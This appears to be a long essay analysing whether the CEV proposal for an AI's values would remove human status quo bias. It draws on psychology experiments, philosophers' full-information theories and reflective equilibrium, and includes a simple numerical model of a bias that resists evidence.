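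However, there is also reason to expect a larger blind spot. In the 2002 surveys, people did not rate themselves as less prone than others to procrastination, or to underestimating how long a task will take. Pronin and colleagues explain that people eventually notice these failings in themselves. A missed deadline is hard to overlook, but status quo bias is harder to notice because a person who rejects an alternative usually never finds out what it would have been like.

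Intelligence doesn't seem to reduce the bias blind spot. West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012), in *Cognitive sophistication does not attenuate the bias blind spot*, found that people with greater cognitive ability had blind spots at least as large as other people's. Mandel and colleagues found a slightly larger blind spot in more able people in both of their experiments, with a correlation of 0.20. West and colleagues also found that people without the blind spot were no better at avoiding the biases themselves. That last result is more worrying for CEV than the blind spot, because it suggests that people can know about a bias and still have it.

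### Giving the person the fact directly

A supporter of CEV can reply that these experiments show the limits of introspection, and that the AI would not have to rely on introspection. Pronin (2006), in *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*, attributes the blind spot partly to people's reliance on it. Biases mostly work outside awareness, but people look for them in their conscious thoughts and motives, find no sign of them, and conclude that they are unbiased.

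*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) describes an experiment that shows how unreliable such self-examination can be. Men looked at photographs of two women and pointed to the one they found more attractive. The researchers then handed each man a photograph and asked him to explain his choice, but sometimes they secretly gave him the other woman's picture. Few of the men noticed, and the rest readily gave reasons. One praised the woman's smile, though he had chosen a woman with a solemn face.

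An AI with a model of the neighbour's mind could find the cause without asking for her reasons. In Yudkowsky's similar example of Fred and Steve, the AI looks at the history of Fred's mind and finds that he wants to kill Steve out of hatred and that his stated reasons are rationalisations. The AI could likewise predict what the neighbour would have thought if the shops had always stayed open on Wednesdays. If she would have demanded strong reasons for closing them, the AI could add that fact to its model of her.

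She would then know a specific fact about her own view of a particular rule, whereas the Stanford students had learned only that most people overrate themselves. Each student could consistently believe that he belonged to the minority who don't. Mandel and colleagues suspect that much of the blind spot comes from this gap between a statement about people in general and a judgement about oneself. The neighbour also couldn't dismiss what she learned, as most of the students did, because the AI would put the true belief in the model, as it does with Fred and the diamond, instead of trying to persuade her.

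I think this reply deals with the blind spot, though what she does with the knowledge is another matter.

 

Experiments have removed the blind spot but have not shown that the bias disappears too. According to Pronin, the blind spot disappears when people learn how little introspection reveals, and Wang and Jeon (2020), in *Bias in bias recognition*, found that it faded when participants predicted their own and other people's behaviour at the same time. But Pronin leaves open whether people who admit to a bias then try to correct for it. West and colleagues' finding suggests that many do not, though they studied people who were aware of bias in general, not people who knew exactly how it had affected one of their judgements.

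The neighbour might also accept the fact but deny that it counts against her. Pronin reports that when people recognise the influence of personal experience on their own side of a dispute, they tend to regard it as enlightening. The neighbour could say that of course she would think differently if she had grown up with open shops, because she would never have learned how pleasant a quiet Wednesday is. Such an answer is sometimes correct. The AI can tell her what caused her view, but she will use her present way of judging to decide whether that cause discredits it.

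### Brandt's test

Philosophers discussed how facts might correct desires long before Yudkowsky proposed CEV. Muehlhauser and Helm place CEV among the "full information" theories of value, which hold roughly that what is good for a person is what she would want if she were fully informed. The philosopher Richard Brandt gave an influential version in his 1979 book *A Theory of the Good and the Right*. His version is especially useful here because it describes a psychological process through which facts are supposed to change desires.

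Brandt called the process cognitive psychotherapy. A person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at moments when they bear on the desire, without anyone praising or blaming her. A desire is rational if it would survive this process and irrational if it would fade. Repetition matters because many desires and aversions are products of conditioning. A man who was bitten by a dog as a child may know that most dogs are harmless and still cross the road to avoid them. Telling him again won't help, but his fear may weaken if he thinks of the fact every time he sees a dog.

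This procedure is more demanding than Fred's, since he needs to learn only once where the diamond is, but it might remove more of the status quo bias. The resident who has just heard about the mayor's cricket may still feel that Wednesday closing is natural, because he has lived with it for forty years. If he remembered the cricket every time he had that feeling, the feeling might wear off. The clause "knew more" doesn't specify whether the extrapolated person merely has a fact or repeatedly brings it to mind.

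Brandt saw that his test could rule out too many desires. If a desire were irrational whenever exposure to facts could conceivably weaken it, a liking for Christmas carols or affection for one's mother might count as irrational, because these too grow out of early associations. He therefore counts a desire as irrational only to the extent that repeated exposure to the facts "would actually diminish it", in a passage that Adrian Piper quotes in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*.

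The limit protects the carols, but it also protects any mistake that is entrenched enough. A woman who learned as a small child that whatever the authorities arrange must be right may keep that trust however often she thinks of the evidence against it. Her trust would then count as rational by Brandt's test, despite its poor foundation. If CEV relied on information alone, it would preserve her trust too, because the AI would have to predict that she would still want what the authorities want after learning the facts.

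Piper objects that Brandt has not drawn a real distinction, since what exposure would "actually" do is as hypothetical as what it could conceivably do. But there does seem to be a difference. Although we can't observe either, what exposure would do is a prediction about a particular person under a specified treatment, while what it could do is only a possibility. An AI would have to be able to make such predictions to extrapolate anyone's volition. A bigger difficulty is that the verdict of Brandt's test depends on how stubborn the person is. If two people held the same groundless preference for the same reason, the test would count it as irrational in the one who gives it up easily and rational in the other.

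Other philosophers doubted that vivid exposure is a reliable guide even when it changes a desire. Allan Gibbard pointed out that someone who dwelt on how her companions digest their food might lose the wish to dine with them, which would not show that the wish was irrational. An AI could similarly destroy a person's harmless attachment to an old custom by making them dwell on its silliest details.

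In a 1994 critique of full-information theories, David Sobel questioned whether one person could know what many different lives are like. Knowing this properly may require living them, and the experience of one life can change how the next one feels. This is a problem for the idea that information will cure status quo bias. Someone who grew up in a town with a free Wednesday afternoon and then tried life without it would experience the change as a loss, while someone who lived the two in the opposite order might experience the change as the end of a nuisance.

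David Velleman's 1988 objection is even more relevant. He argued that people can represent the same facts in many ways, that different representations can affect their desires differently, and that none is the uniquely correct, ideally vivid one. The AI could tell the resident that if the shops opened on Wednesdays, the shopkeepers would lose a free afternoon and gain some trade. Or it could start from a town where the shops are open and tell him that if they closed, the shopkeepers would lose some trade and gain a free afternoon. Both descriptions are true and cover the same facts. But if he weighs losses more heavily than gains, he may favour keeping the shops closed after hearing the first and keeping them open after hearing the second.

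Yudkowsky's definition doesn't specify how the AI should describe the choices. If the AI describes every alternative as a departure from present arrangements, which is the natural way to describe a change, it will bring status quo bias into the extrapolation along with the facts. The designers could tell it to describe each choice from both sides and look for preferences that depend on the starting point. That would probably catch much of the bias, but it would be hard to distinguish from the separate debiasing step that the "knew more" clause was supposed to make unnecessary.

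## Thinking faster and longer: whether more reasoning removes the bias

New facts don't change how a person judges. The clause "thought faster" could, because it gives her more time and mental power to reconsider how she judges. After a year of thought, the neighbour who demands strong reasons for opening the shops on Wednesdays might stop demanding them, or she might find better arguments for keeping the shops closed.

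### More of the same thinking, or better thinking

Yudkowsky uses "thought faster" to include thinking smarter, but he limits the AI to "straightforward transforms of existing cognitive processes", such as running them on more neurons or more computing power. The extrapolated person therefore reasons in the ways she already does, with more resources. Yudkowsky expects this to reduce disagreements that arise because some people have solved a problem badly.

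Suppose a girl adds a half and a third by adding the top numbers and then the bottom numbers, which gives two fifths. If she repeats the sum the same way, she will get two fifths again, and thinking faster would only get her that answer sooner. With more time, though, she might notice that two fifths is less than the half she started with. She would then know her rule is wrong and could look for a better one.

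The clause gives people a chance to find a better method but doesn't supply one. The girl found her mistake because she was already sure that adding one amount to another makes it bigger, and her answer contradicted this. A mother who favours the eight o'clock school start may never encounter such a contradiction. She would have to imagine a school that had always started at nine, realise that she would defend nine o'clock just as firmly, and take this as a reason to trust her judgement less. A year is plenty of time to do this, but she needs some reason to try.

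The later version on Arbital goes a little further. It has people consider more arguments and also assess whether they are valid, which takes skill as well as time. But validity is judged by conditions the people themselves would endorse for telling a valid argument from something that merely changes their minds, such as a rotating pattern of pixels that hacks the brain. Someone who thinks "we have always done it this way" is a good argument would endorse conditions that count it as valid.

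### Conservative answers from people who think less

The best evidence that more thought would reduce the bias comes from studies in which people think less. If existence bias and longevity bias are shortcuts that save effort, people should rely on them more when they have little effort to spare.

*Low-Effort Thought Promotes Political Conservatism* (Eidelman, Crandall and colleagues, 2012) reports four studies of a related idea. In one, the researchers asked people leaving a bar how far they agreed with ten political statements, and measured the alcohol in their breath. According to Briggs, in *Conservatives Produced By “Low Effort” Thinking*, a hostile commentary that quotes the results, 85 people took part, and one statement was that production and trade should be free of government interference. Drunker people gave more conservative answers, whether they called themselves liberals or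 conservatives. The association was modest (a coefficient of 0.21) after adjusting for sex, education and declared politics. The researchers acknowledge that conservatives might drink more, although the blog post *Don't Drink and Vote* (2012) notes that liberals and conservatives were equally likely to get drunk.

The other three studies were experiments. In one, students who had to count tones while filling in a political questionnaire gave more conservative and less liberal answers than students who could concentrate. In another, participants who had only 1.5 seconds to rate each phrase liked conservative phrases, such as "law and order", more than those who could take their time, but did not like liberal ones, such as "civil rights", significantly less. In the last, participants told to give their first response rated conservative phrases more highly than those told to think hard. Separate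 raters had found the liberal and conservative items equally complex, so the distracted or hurried participants were not just choosing whatever was easier to understand.

In Pacific Standard's *Is Conservatism Our Default Ideology?*, Eidelman says that someone with a knee-jerk conservative reaction may change their mind after more thought. In the University of Arkansas' *Using Less Effort to Think, Opinions Lean More Conservative*, he says he is not accusing conservatives of thinking lightly. If his first remark is right, it supports the view that the clauses are enough.

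But conservatism is not the same as status quo bias. The researchers include in conservatism a preference for the status quo, acceptance of hierarchy, and a tendency to hold people responsible for what happens to them. A conservative view can also call for change, as when someone wants trade free of interference in a country whose government regulates it. *On Second Thought*, Van Berkel's (2013) thesis on low-effort thinking, provides the closest link to the bias itself. It reports that earlier work on existence bias found a stronger preference for the status quo when people had something else to keep in mind.

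These studies also mostly compare ordinary thinking with impaired thinking, while the clause would add to ordinary thinking. Even if impaired thinking strengthens the bias, extra thinking may not weaken it. Only the last experiment told anyone to think hard, and it compared them with people told not to, so the whole difference could have come from the second group thinking less than usual.

It is also unclear whether the effect is reliable. Yilmaz and Saribay (2016), in *An attempt to clarify the link between cognitive style and political ideology*, tried to reproduce the result for distracted participants with 104 students in Istanbul, compared with 38 people in the original experiment. About half the students had to remember strings of six or seven letters and numbers while they read two news stories, one about a law that let the government ban websites within four hours of a complaint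 and the other about rehabilitating prisoners. The distracted students were, if anything, slightly more liberal on both issues, but neither difference was significant. Their long-standing political attitudes did not change either.

This failure may have occurred because the task was too hard to work as intended. Almost nobody could remember the strings exactly, and Yilmaz and Saribay had no proper check that the task changed how people thought. They had also tried to make students more analytical by having them write about a time when careful reasoning had served them well, or by printing the questions in a font that was hard to read. Neither method improved performance on reasoning problems. Studies of moral dilemmas have conflicting results too. *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* describes an experiment with 82 people in which a distracting task did not change their judgements, and later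 experiments in which it made people less willing to sacrifice one person to save several.

Van Berkel studied a different part of conservatism, the acceptance of hierarchy, which is closer to system justification. Drunker bar patrons valued hierarchy more and equality less. So did people she told to answer superficially, although in a repeat of that experiment only the value they placed on hierarchy changed. Tiring people out beforehand had no significant effect. *Hierarchy, dominance, and deliberation*, a set of six studies she later published with colleagues, found that tiring people out did raise their support for hierarchy. But she also cites research in which low effort favoured equality. People who divide goods among a group often default to equal shares, especially when distracted, and in one study they asked for more for themselves when they could concentrate fully. Extra thought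 would sometimes remove a fair shortcut as well as unfair ones.

Eidelman and colleagues concede, in a sentence that Briggs quotes, that cognitive load, alcohol and distraction probably don't affect well-rehearsed political positions. A student rating an unfamiliar phrase in a second and a half has to improvise an opinion, but most people have rehearsed their views on schools, marriage and property for decades. If effort mainly affects improvised opinions, more reasoning could quickly reduce the bias where the stakes are low but leave it where Yudkowsky most wants CEV to find mistakes.

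### Philosophers who took their time

Professional philosophers are a harder test, because they have spent years practising the kind of thinking that the clause would extend. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They asked half of each group to reflect on arguments for and against their first reaction and on other ways of describing the case. Those asked to reflect had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering, and they took a median of 98 seconds on the first case, compared with 49 for the rest.

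Participants first rated two versions of the trolley problem. In one, you can save five people by switching a runaway boxcar to a side track, where it will kill one. In the other, you save the five by pushing a hiker into its path or by dropping someone through a trapdoor. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), participants gave throwing the switch an average of 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. Those who had just condemned a push or a drop seem to have adjusted their view of the switch to match.

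They then chose between two responses to a disaster, such as a disease expected to kill 800 people. One programme would save 200 for certain, and the other had a one in four chance of saving everyone. When the first disaster they read about was described by how many people would die, 79 per cent of philosophers chose the gamble, compared with 32 per cent when it was described by how many would be saved. The figures for the other academics were similar, at 83 and 43 per cent.

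Reflection did not detectably reduce either effect, although the study was large enough to detect even a small reduction. Philosophers were no less affected than other academics. Those who knew these puzzles well, called themselves experts on them or said they already had a stable opinion did no better than other philosophers. Although reflection left the influence of the order intact, it did change participants' answers. Those who reflected gave both trolley cases the same rating 39 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for the others.

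The result about lives saved and lost carries over to one part of status quo bias, because it depends on loss aversion, which also makes people favour what they already have. The psychologist David Mandel has objected that people may read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", in which case their choices are sensible. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the same wording should then have had the same effect in the second disaster, but answers there moved towards those people gave under the opposite description.

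It carries over less well to existence bias. Someone who finds a painting more pleasing because it is old isn't comparing a gain with a loss, and she might discover on reflection that the date had influenced her. The order effect is a better parallel in one respect, because people nearly always know existing arrangements before they hear of any alternative, and may judge the alternative by what they have already accepted.

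More reasoning could also turn a biased judgement into a principle. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked whether harming one person to help several is morally better, worse or the same when the harm is personal and face-to-face. Among philosophers who had read about dropping someone through a trapdoor, 32 per cent said personal harm was better, compared with 22 per cent of those who had read about pushing someone. The choice of example had no detectable effect on other academics' answers. In an earlier study by the same pair, the order of the cases also affected how many philosophers thought killing someone as a means was worse than killing them as a side effect, but that result did not recur in 2015. If philosophers do adjust their principles to suit their latest judgements, a biased person who reasons the same way could end up with a theory that supports her bias.

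### More mental power

The clause adds thinking power as well as time, and comparing people of different cognitive ability offers some evidence about the effect of more power. In a series of studies published in 2008, the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West found that many familiar biases were unrelated to cognitive ability among university students. These included responding differently to the same outcome when it is described as a gain or a loss, judging harmful acts more severely than harmful omissions, and continuing a project because money has already been spent on it. More able students did avoid some other errors, such as accepting a bad argument because its conclusion is believable.

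Stanovich and West's explanation for the difference is similar to the one for the girl's mistake with fractions. Ability helps when a person notices that her first answer needs checking and knows a rule that would correct it. Otherwise, a cleverer person makes the same mistake. The bias blind spot, which is no smaller in able people, makes them less likely to notice that their answer needs checking.

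The list does not include existence bias or longevity bias, but favouring omissions and honouring past spending are closely related to status quo bias, since both keep people on their present course. The comparison with CEV is still loose, because students at one university differ much less from one another than from versions of themselves with many times the computing power. Even if a small difference in ability does not help anyone notice the bias, a very large one might let people imagine several histories of their town at once and see how their preference changes from one to the next.

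*Do Smarter People Have More Conservative Economic Attitudes?* cites a review in which 57 of 67 studies linked higher cognitive ability to less conservative views. These correlations don't show that more reasoning removes status quo bias, because an opinion may be biased or not depending on how the person came to it.

### Reasoning towards a conclusion

People who want a particular answer may use extra ability to reach it. Dan Kahan, who studies law and psychology, and his colleagues showed about 1,100 Americans a small table of results. Some were told the table was about whether a skin cream cured a rash, and others that the same numbers were about whether a ban on carrying concealed handguns reduced crime. The raw counts suggested the wrong answer, and finding the right one required comparing proportions. Participants who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream question. On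 the gun ban question, they did better mainly when the right answer suited their politics, so political disagreement was greatest among the most numerate participants.

This could happen because a numerate person who dislikes the obvious answer checks it and finds the error, while one who likes it stops there. Some attempts to repeat the result have found the wider disagreement among numerate people, but others have not. The wider literature is also unclear. *Motivated Cognition in Cooperation*, a review of how people bend their beliefs to suit their wishes, reports that neither time pressure nor sedatives changed this tendency in the studies it covers. Some studies found more bias when people reflected more.

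These results apply to system justification, where people want their society to be fair. They apply much less to the study in which chocolate tasted better to people who thought it was older, because those people had no position to defend. Where status quo bias depends on a motive, the evidence gives little reason to expect more thought to reduce it, and some reason to fear that more thought would make it worse.

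*Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought* illustrates the danger with a student who detests Kant's prose, finds one harsh critique of Kant and adopts its arguments. He would accept another harsh critique in its place, but he never looks for a charitable one. An extra year of reading would improve his case against Kant without making him more likely to change his mind. The neighbour could use her year in the same way, replacing each refuted argument for Wednesday closing with a new one. An AI with a model of her mind could see that her reasons kept changing while her conclusion stayed the same, but the clause contains no instruction to act on that.

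### A minute and a half against a year

A supporter of CEV can fairly object that all this evidence comes from very short periods of thought. Yudkowsky imagines a person who thinks for a year. At eight hours a day, that is about a hundred thousand times as long as the 98 seconds that Schwitzgebel and Cushman's reflective participants typically spent on their first case. Someone who fails to notice a bias in a minute and a half could still notice it after months of thought.

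The philosophers partly answer this objection, since many had thought about trolley problems for years. Forty per cent said they had a stable opinion about them before the experiment. Among the professors who specialised in ethics, 26 per cent rated the two trolley cases equally when the switch came first and 56 per cent when it came second. This subgroup had only 99 people, so their apparently larger order effect may be due to chance. But a rating given in a minute or two may also differ from the view the same professor would defend in a book, and the AI would need the considered view. Schwitzgebel and Cushman were surprised by their results and are still inclined to think that enough expertise would protect people from order effects.

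Researchers would have to vary reflection time over a much wider range to find out more. They could tell half the participants that a degree requires 32 credit hours and the other half that it requires 38, then ask both groups to rate the 32-hour requirement after ten seconds, a minute, an hour, a week and a month of thought. The gap between the two groups' average ratings would measure the bias each time, because only the supposed status quo differs between them. If the gap shrank steadily towards zero, the clause could probably remove the bias unaided. If it shrank and then levelled off, part of the bias would come from haste and the rest would need some other remedy. If it stayed level, more thought would not reduce the bias, and if it grew, more thought would make the bias worse.

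Measurements after two short intervals could not distinguish these patterns. Suppose the gap is 1 point after ten seconds and 0.8 after a minute. The gap might keep falling by a fifth every time reflection becomes six times as long, which would leave a little under 0.2 after a year of eight-hour days. But the same two measurements also fit a gap that levels off at 0.75, in which case a year of thought would be hardly better than a few minutes.

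Recent work has not covered anything like this range. *And the Next Thing You Know*, a set of studies on arguments that a small change will lead to a disastrous one, comes closest. People often defend the status quo with such arguments. The studies found that conservatives rated them as more logical than liberals did, and that a greater reliance on intuition statistically accounted for part of the difference. According to PsyPost's *Conservatives are more prone to slippery slope thinking*, the researchers then told some participants to think carefully and made them wait ten seconds before answering, and the results supported this explanation. Nobody seems to have assigned the status quo at random and then let people think about it for weeks.

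Even that experiment would have to measure the gap between the groups rather than how many people ended up preferring the existing requirement. If both groups came to favour 32 hours after a month, those who had started with 32 would still seem biased toward the status quo, even though those who had started with 38 had reached the same answer.

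## Wishing to be better: when a person would disown the bias, and when the bias protects itself

A person can know she has a bias, think about it for a year, and still keep it because she doesn't mind having it. Two of CEV's clauses take into account how she feels about her own traits. "Were more the people we wished we were" includes her wishes about her own character, and "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" lets her exclude some of her desires and traits from the extrapolation.

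### Fred and Steve

In Yudkowsky's case of Fred and Steve, Fred says he has to kill Steve because Steve hurts people. The AI finds that this is a rationalisation of hatred, but also that Fred believes hatred is never a good enough reason to kill, and that he hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. It predicts that his wish to be free of hatred would grow stronger over the years, even after he learned that celestial beings are a myth. It then reduces the hatred in its model of Fred, and the modelled Fred no longer wants Steve dead and is horrified that he ever did.

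Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. He calls this a medium-distance extrapolation because today's Fred would need a lot of persuading. He suspects that if people could routinely edit their own minds, Fred's regret would seem as ordinary as his regret at picking the wrong box.

The argument depends on everything the AI found. If hatred had not caused Fred's decision, his wish to stop hating would be irrelevant to it. If he did not wish to stop hating, the AI would have no reason to reduce the hatred, which belongs to him as much as his other feelings do. And if the wish had depended on the myth, it would have disappeared when he learned the truth.

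The case suggests that the extrapolation drops any bias if the person would notice that it affects her judgement and would wish to be without it. The AI can notice the bias for her, but the wish has to be hers.

The clause "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" covers some further cases, because a person can want a trait left out of a decision without wanting to lose it. A judge who loves her son does not want to love him less, but she would not want that love to decide his trial. A resident of the old German town might love its crooked streets and still not want her affection to determine where her grandchildren may build.

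### Who would disown the bias

People who use a mental shortcut often have no stake in it. Suppose an AI showed a participant in the chocolate study that she would have given a lower rating if she had thought the brand was newer. She was trying to judge the taste, so she would probably want the AI to discount the effect of the brand's age. The researchers didn't ask participants about this, but it seems a safe guess.

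The neighbour who supports Wednesday closing might agree to a similar correction, even without a specific wish to overcome status quo bias. Fred's wish to hate nobody covered Steve, though he never wished specifically to stop hating him. If the neighbour wishes to judge things on their merits, her wish covers the higher standard she sets for change, provided she accepts that it is unfair. She might instead think it is prudent.

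System justification is harder to disown. Suppose the poor man who says the distribution of wealth is fair could see a printout of his emotions, like the campaigner against green shoes in Arbital's example. It would show unease when someone criticises the system and relief when someone defends it. Neither feeling is as shameful as the campaigner's bitterness, and the poor man can describe the pattern in flattering terms. He may call it loyalty, because people also flinch when someone insults their family, or realism, because he has stopped wasting energy on resentment that would change nothing.

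The AI could go beyond the printout and check these descriptions by predicting how fair he would find the same distribution if he were free to emigrate. If he would find it less fair, realism can't be the whole explanation, though loyalty still might be. But even if he accepted that his motive was a need to see the system as fair, he might not wish to lose that need. Believing that the system is fair keeps him from feeling humiliated every day by arrangements he cannot change.

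Giving the poor man more self-control would not settle the matter. Arbital acknowledges that this kind of improvement raises the question of which parts of a person should control which others. If he needs calm but also has a nagging suspicion that rich people wrote the rules, more self-control could help him either face the suspicion or suppress it.

The wish to be better could even strengthen the bias. Suppose a woman resents the custom that gave her brothers the family farm and left her nothing. She is ashamed of her resentment, because people in her village admire contented daughters, and she wishes she were one. If the AI moved her towards the person she wished she were, it would reduce her resentment, as it reduced Fred's hatred, and so remove her objection to the custom.

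Yudkowsky's procedure offers some protection here, because the AI predicts how the wish itself would change. The woman might stop wanting to be contented once she understood that her contentment mainly benefited her brothers. But people get many of their ideals from the society they live in, so a second-order wish can contain the same bias it is supposed to correct.

Some people may have no relevant wish. Yudkowsky considers the possibility that only a few people wish to be better. He doubts that most of humanity lacks any such wish, but he calls his own reasoning on this point worthless. His worry is about kindness and fairness, which people at least commonly admire. But someone who longs to be kinder may never have thought about whether she overvalues old things.

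### What people need to correct a judgement

In 1994 the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke described what people need to correct an influence on their own thinking. They used the term "mental contamination" for unwanted judgements, emotions or behaviour that result from mental processes a person is unaware of or cannot control. A later account gives the example of Ms Green, who argues against hiring Mr Jones and then wonders whether his race influenced her. If she were happy for race to influence her, she would be prejudiced, but her judgement would not be contaminated, because it would not be unwanted. CEV's second-order clauses likewise distinguish influences a person wants from those they don't.

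On Wilson and Brekke's account, a person can successfully correct a bias only if she is aware of it, is motivated to correct it, knows its direction and size, and has enough control over her thinking to make the adjustment. Ms Green might want to be fair and suspect that race had counted against Mr Jones, but not know how much to raise her opinion of him. If she raised it too far, her opinion would be wrong in the other direction.

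Warning people about a bias has uneven results. Econlib's *Overcoming Bias* (2010) quotes Wilson and Brekke's review of experiments in which researchers warned people about potentially biasing information. The review describes "a wide range of seemingly contradictory effects". In some experiments the warning eliminated the information's influence, while in others people corrected too little, too much or not at all.

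An AI carrying out CEV could meet most of the conditions on a person's behalf. "Knew more" would supply awareness, since the AI can tell the neighbour what caused her view, and it would also supply the direction and size of the influence. Suppose she rates Wednesday closing at 7 out of 9, and the AI predicts that she would have rated it at 4 in a town where the shops had always stayed open. The difference in history then accounts for three points. She still has to decide what an unbiased rating would be, because someone who grew up with open shops may be biased towards them. The right answer could lie between 4 and 7, and "thought faster" gives her time to work it out.

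Extrapolation supplies the control a person may lack. Fred might try for years to stop hating Steve and fail, but the AI can reduce the hatred in its model of him and see what he would want without it. Similarly, the neighbour wouldn't need the willpower to stop favouring what she is used to, because the AI could predict what she would want if she succeeded.

This is the strongest argument that CEV corrects for status quo bias on its own. People often fail to correct their biases because they can't see, measure or stop them, and the AI need not share any of these limits. Anyone who would rather not have status quo bias would lose it in the extrapolation, even if the designers never mentioned it. The uneven results of warning people about a bias would not count against this argument, because a warning does little more than make them aware of it.

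Motivation is the exception, because the clause "were more the people we wished we were" fulfills a wish the person has, or would develop with more knowledge and thought, but doesn't create one. The case for self-correction therefore depends on whether people would want the correction, and they may have to decide while still biased.

### Starting from the foothills

Yudkowsky discusses a similar difficulty in reply to Samantha Atkins, who asked whether the best vision for humanity might belong to a few unusually wise people. He asks how the AI could know what is wiser, except by looking at people's own judgement of wisdom. He shows why it has to start there with an invented word, "flongy". You can't find out what "flongy" means by asking how you would define it if you were flongier, because you would already need the definition to answer.

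You can, however, ask how you would define wisdom if you knew more and thought faster. The AI could then model a version of you who is wiser by that definition, ask her for a better one, and repeat until the definition stops changing. Yudkowsky writes that the extrapolation must climb "from the foothills of your current self", because it can't use your final volition as a guide before reaching it.

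How extrapolation changes a person depends on what they currently mean by wisdom. Suppose Anna and Ruth have the same information, but Anna thinks a wise person judges each rule by its effects, while Ruth thinks a wise person respects what earlier generations settled. After one round of extrapolation, Ruth is wiser by her own definition, so she respects those earlier decisions more. Her next definition of wisdom may be even more conservative. New facts could make her less conservative, but she would judge their importance by a standard that came from the previous round.

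The order in which the AI asks its questions also matters. Yudkowsky treats "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" separately because the AI asks whether Fred wants a desire included in his volition before it asks what kind of AI his extrapolated volition would choose. It isn't clear how much Fred would have learned when he answered. If the AI asked the poor man today, he would call his motive loyalty and want it counted, and it would then influence how he interpreted everything he learned. He might want the motive excluded if the AI asked after he had learned how his view depended on being unable to leave.

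Yudkowsky would accept a rule that lets the AI try a different order of evaluation if the first fails to produce enough agreement. The rule is meant for extrapolations that have no clear result, so it wouldn't help the poor man if the first order gave a clear result with his motive still included.

Repeating the process may not bring everyone to the same endpoint. Yudkowsky is writing about starting definitions that programmers might choose when he allows for different stable endpoints, but people's different starting characters could have the same effect. He suggests that the AI might use the extrapolated opinions of humane philosophers to see whether one endpoint stands out. If several remained, he would accept any that gave people a nice place to live. That is reasonable if the endpoints are all good in different ways, but less reassuring if people at one of them live with an injustice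 they have stopped noticing.

### A bias that raises the standard of proof

A simple model with invented numbers shows how a bias could survive repeated extrapolation. Let b be the strength of the neighbour's status quo bias. In each round, the AI gives her evidence of strength 5 that the bias is a mistake. She accepts it only if it exceeds her standard of proof, which is 3 + b. An unbiased person's standard would be 3, but hers is higher because giving up her usual way of judging is itself a change, and she demands stronger evidence for changes.

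She accepts the evidence if it is greater than 3 + b, where b is her current bias. Her bias then halves; otherwise it stays the same.

| Case | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence 5, weak bias | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Evidence 5, strong bias | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Evidence 7, strong bias | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| Evidence 5, strong bias after an outside cut of 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.1875 |

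With a bias of 1, her standard is 4, so evidence of 5 is enough. Her bias then shrinks, which lowers her standard and makes the evidence more convincing in the next round. With a bias of 3, her standard is 6, and she rejects the same evidence however many times she considers it. The dividing line is a bias of 2. Two people who start at 1.9 and 2.1 would seem almost identical, but the first would end up near zero and the second would stay at 2.1.

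The neighbour who starts with a bias of 3 can overcome it if the evidence is raised to 7. The evidence needs to be that strong for only one round, because her bias then falls to 1.5 and her standard to 4.5, which evidence of 5 can meet. Cutting her bias by 1.5 from outside has the same effect. The cut doesn't have to remove all of the bias, because she removes the rest herself. In this case, any cut of more than 1 would be enough.

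The extra evidence corresponds to what "knew more" and "thought faster" might provide, and reducing the bias from outside corresponds to a debiasing step. Adding evidence is less intrusive, but the AI can't make the evidence stronger than the truth allows. In this model, however strong the evidence is, a strong enough bias can resist it.

That result depends on several assumptions. The most basic is that status quo bias raises the standard for evidence against itself. Blanchar and colleagues studied the standards people set for changing rules, not what it takes to give up a habit of judgement. The result also depends on each extra point of bias raising the standard by a full point. If it were only half a point, a neighbour with a bias of 3 would have a standard of 4.5, and evidence of 5 would free her.

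Her response in the model is also all or nothing. Suppose instead that evidence below her standard still reduced her bias by a tenth each round. A bias of 3 would then fall below 2 after four rounds and halve in every round after that. The billboard study gives some reason to expect a gradual response, because students rated the case for changing a law more highly as the evidence for change improved. But the bias never grows in the model, as it might in someone with a motive to defend his society. Whether a strong bias gets stuck depends largely on how people respond to evidence they consider insufficient, which experiments could measure.

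### Reflective equilibrium

Philosophers have had a similar dispute about reflective equilibrium, the method John Rawls proposed for moral and political philosophy. Knight's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it as the mutual adjustment of principles and judgements. You start with your moral judgements, look for principles that would explain them, and revise either side until the two agree. The method is closely connected to CEV, as Yudkowsky wrote in his 2008 post *What I Think, If Not Why* that an AI should "superpose the possible reflective equilibria of the whole human species" and look for the result with the most coherent support.

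Rawls wanted people to start from considered judgements, which they make when they are calm and reasonably well informed and have nothing to gain from the answer. But someone could meet these conditions and still be confidently and badly wrong. In 2010 the philosophers Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath argued that the method can then preserve the initial fault. Knight links their argument to a proposed rule that would exclude unjustified beliefs from the start. For the neighbour, this might mean that before the extrapolation began, she would have to discard her belief that old rules are good rules, which would be a kind of debiasing step.

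Defenders of the method mostly reject such a rule, because they think people can't know which beliefs are justified until they have considered all the relevant theories and arguments, which is the purpose of the method. Knight attributes a version of this reply to Walden, whose *In defense of reflective equilibrium* (2013) argues that the critics misunderstand the method. The reply is persuasive when it is unclear whether a starting belief is mistaken, as with the residents' love of their crooked streets. It is weaker when the belief also affects which arguments the person finds good, because considering every argument may then only confirm the belief.

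Defenders can also point out how much the method requires people to consider. In a narrow equilibrium, people only tidy up their existing judgements. In a wide equilibrium, they examine a large range of principles, the arguments for and against them, and findings from psychology and other sciences, and they may end up rejecting most of what they first believed. Millgram (2014), in *Some Uses of Reflective Equilibrium*, finds it plausible that philosophers moved from narrow to wide equilibrium to answer the complaint that the method was too conservative, though he doubts that the method can achieve everything its supporters expect.

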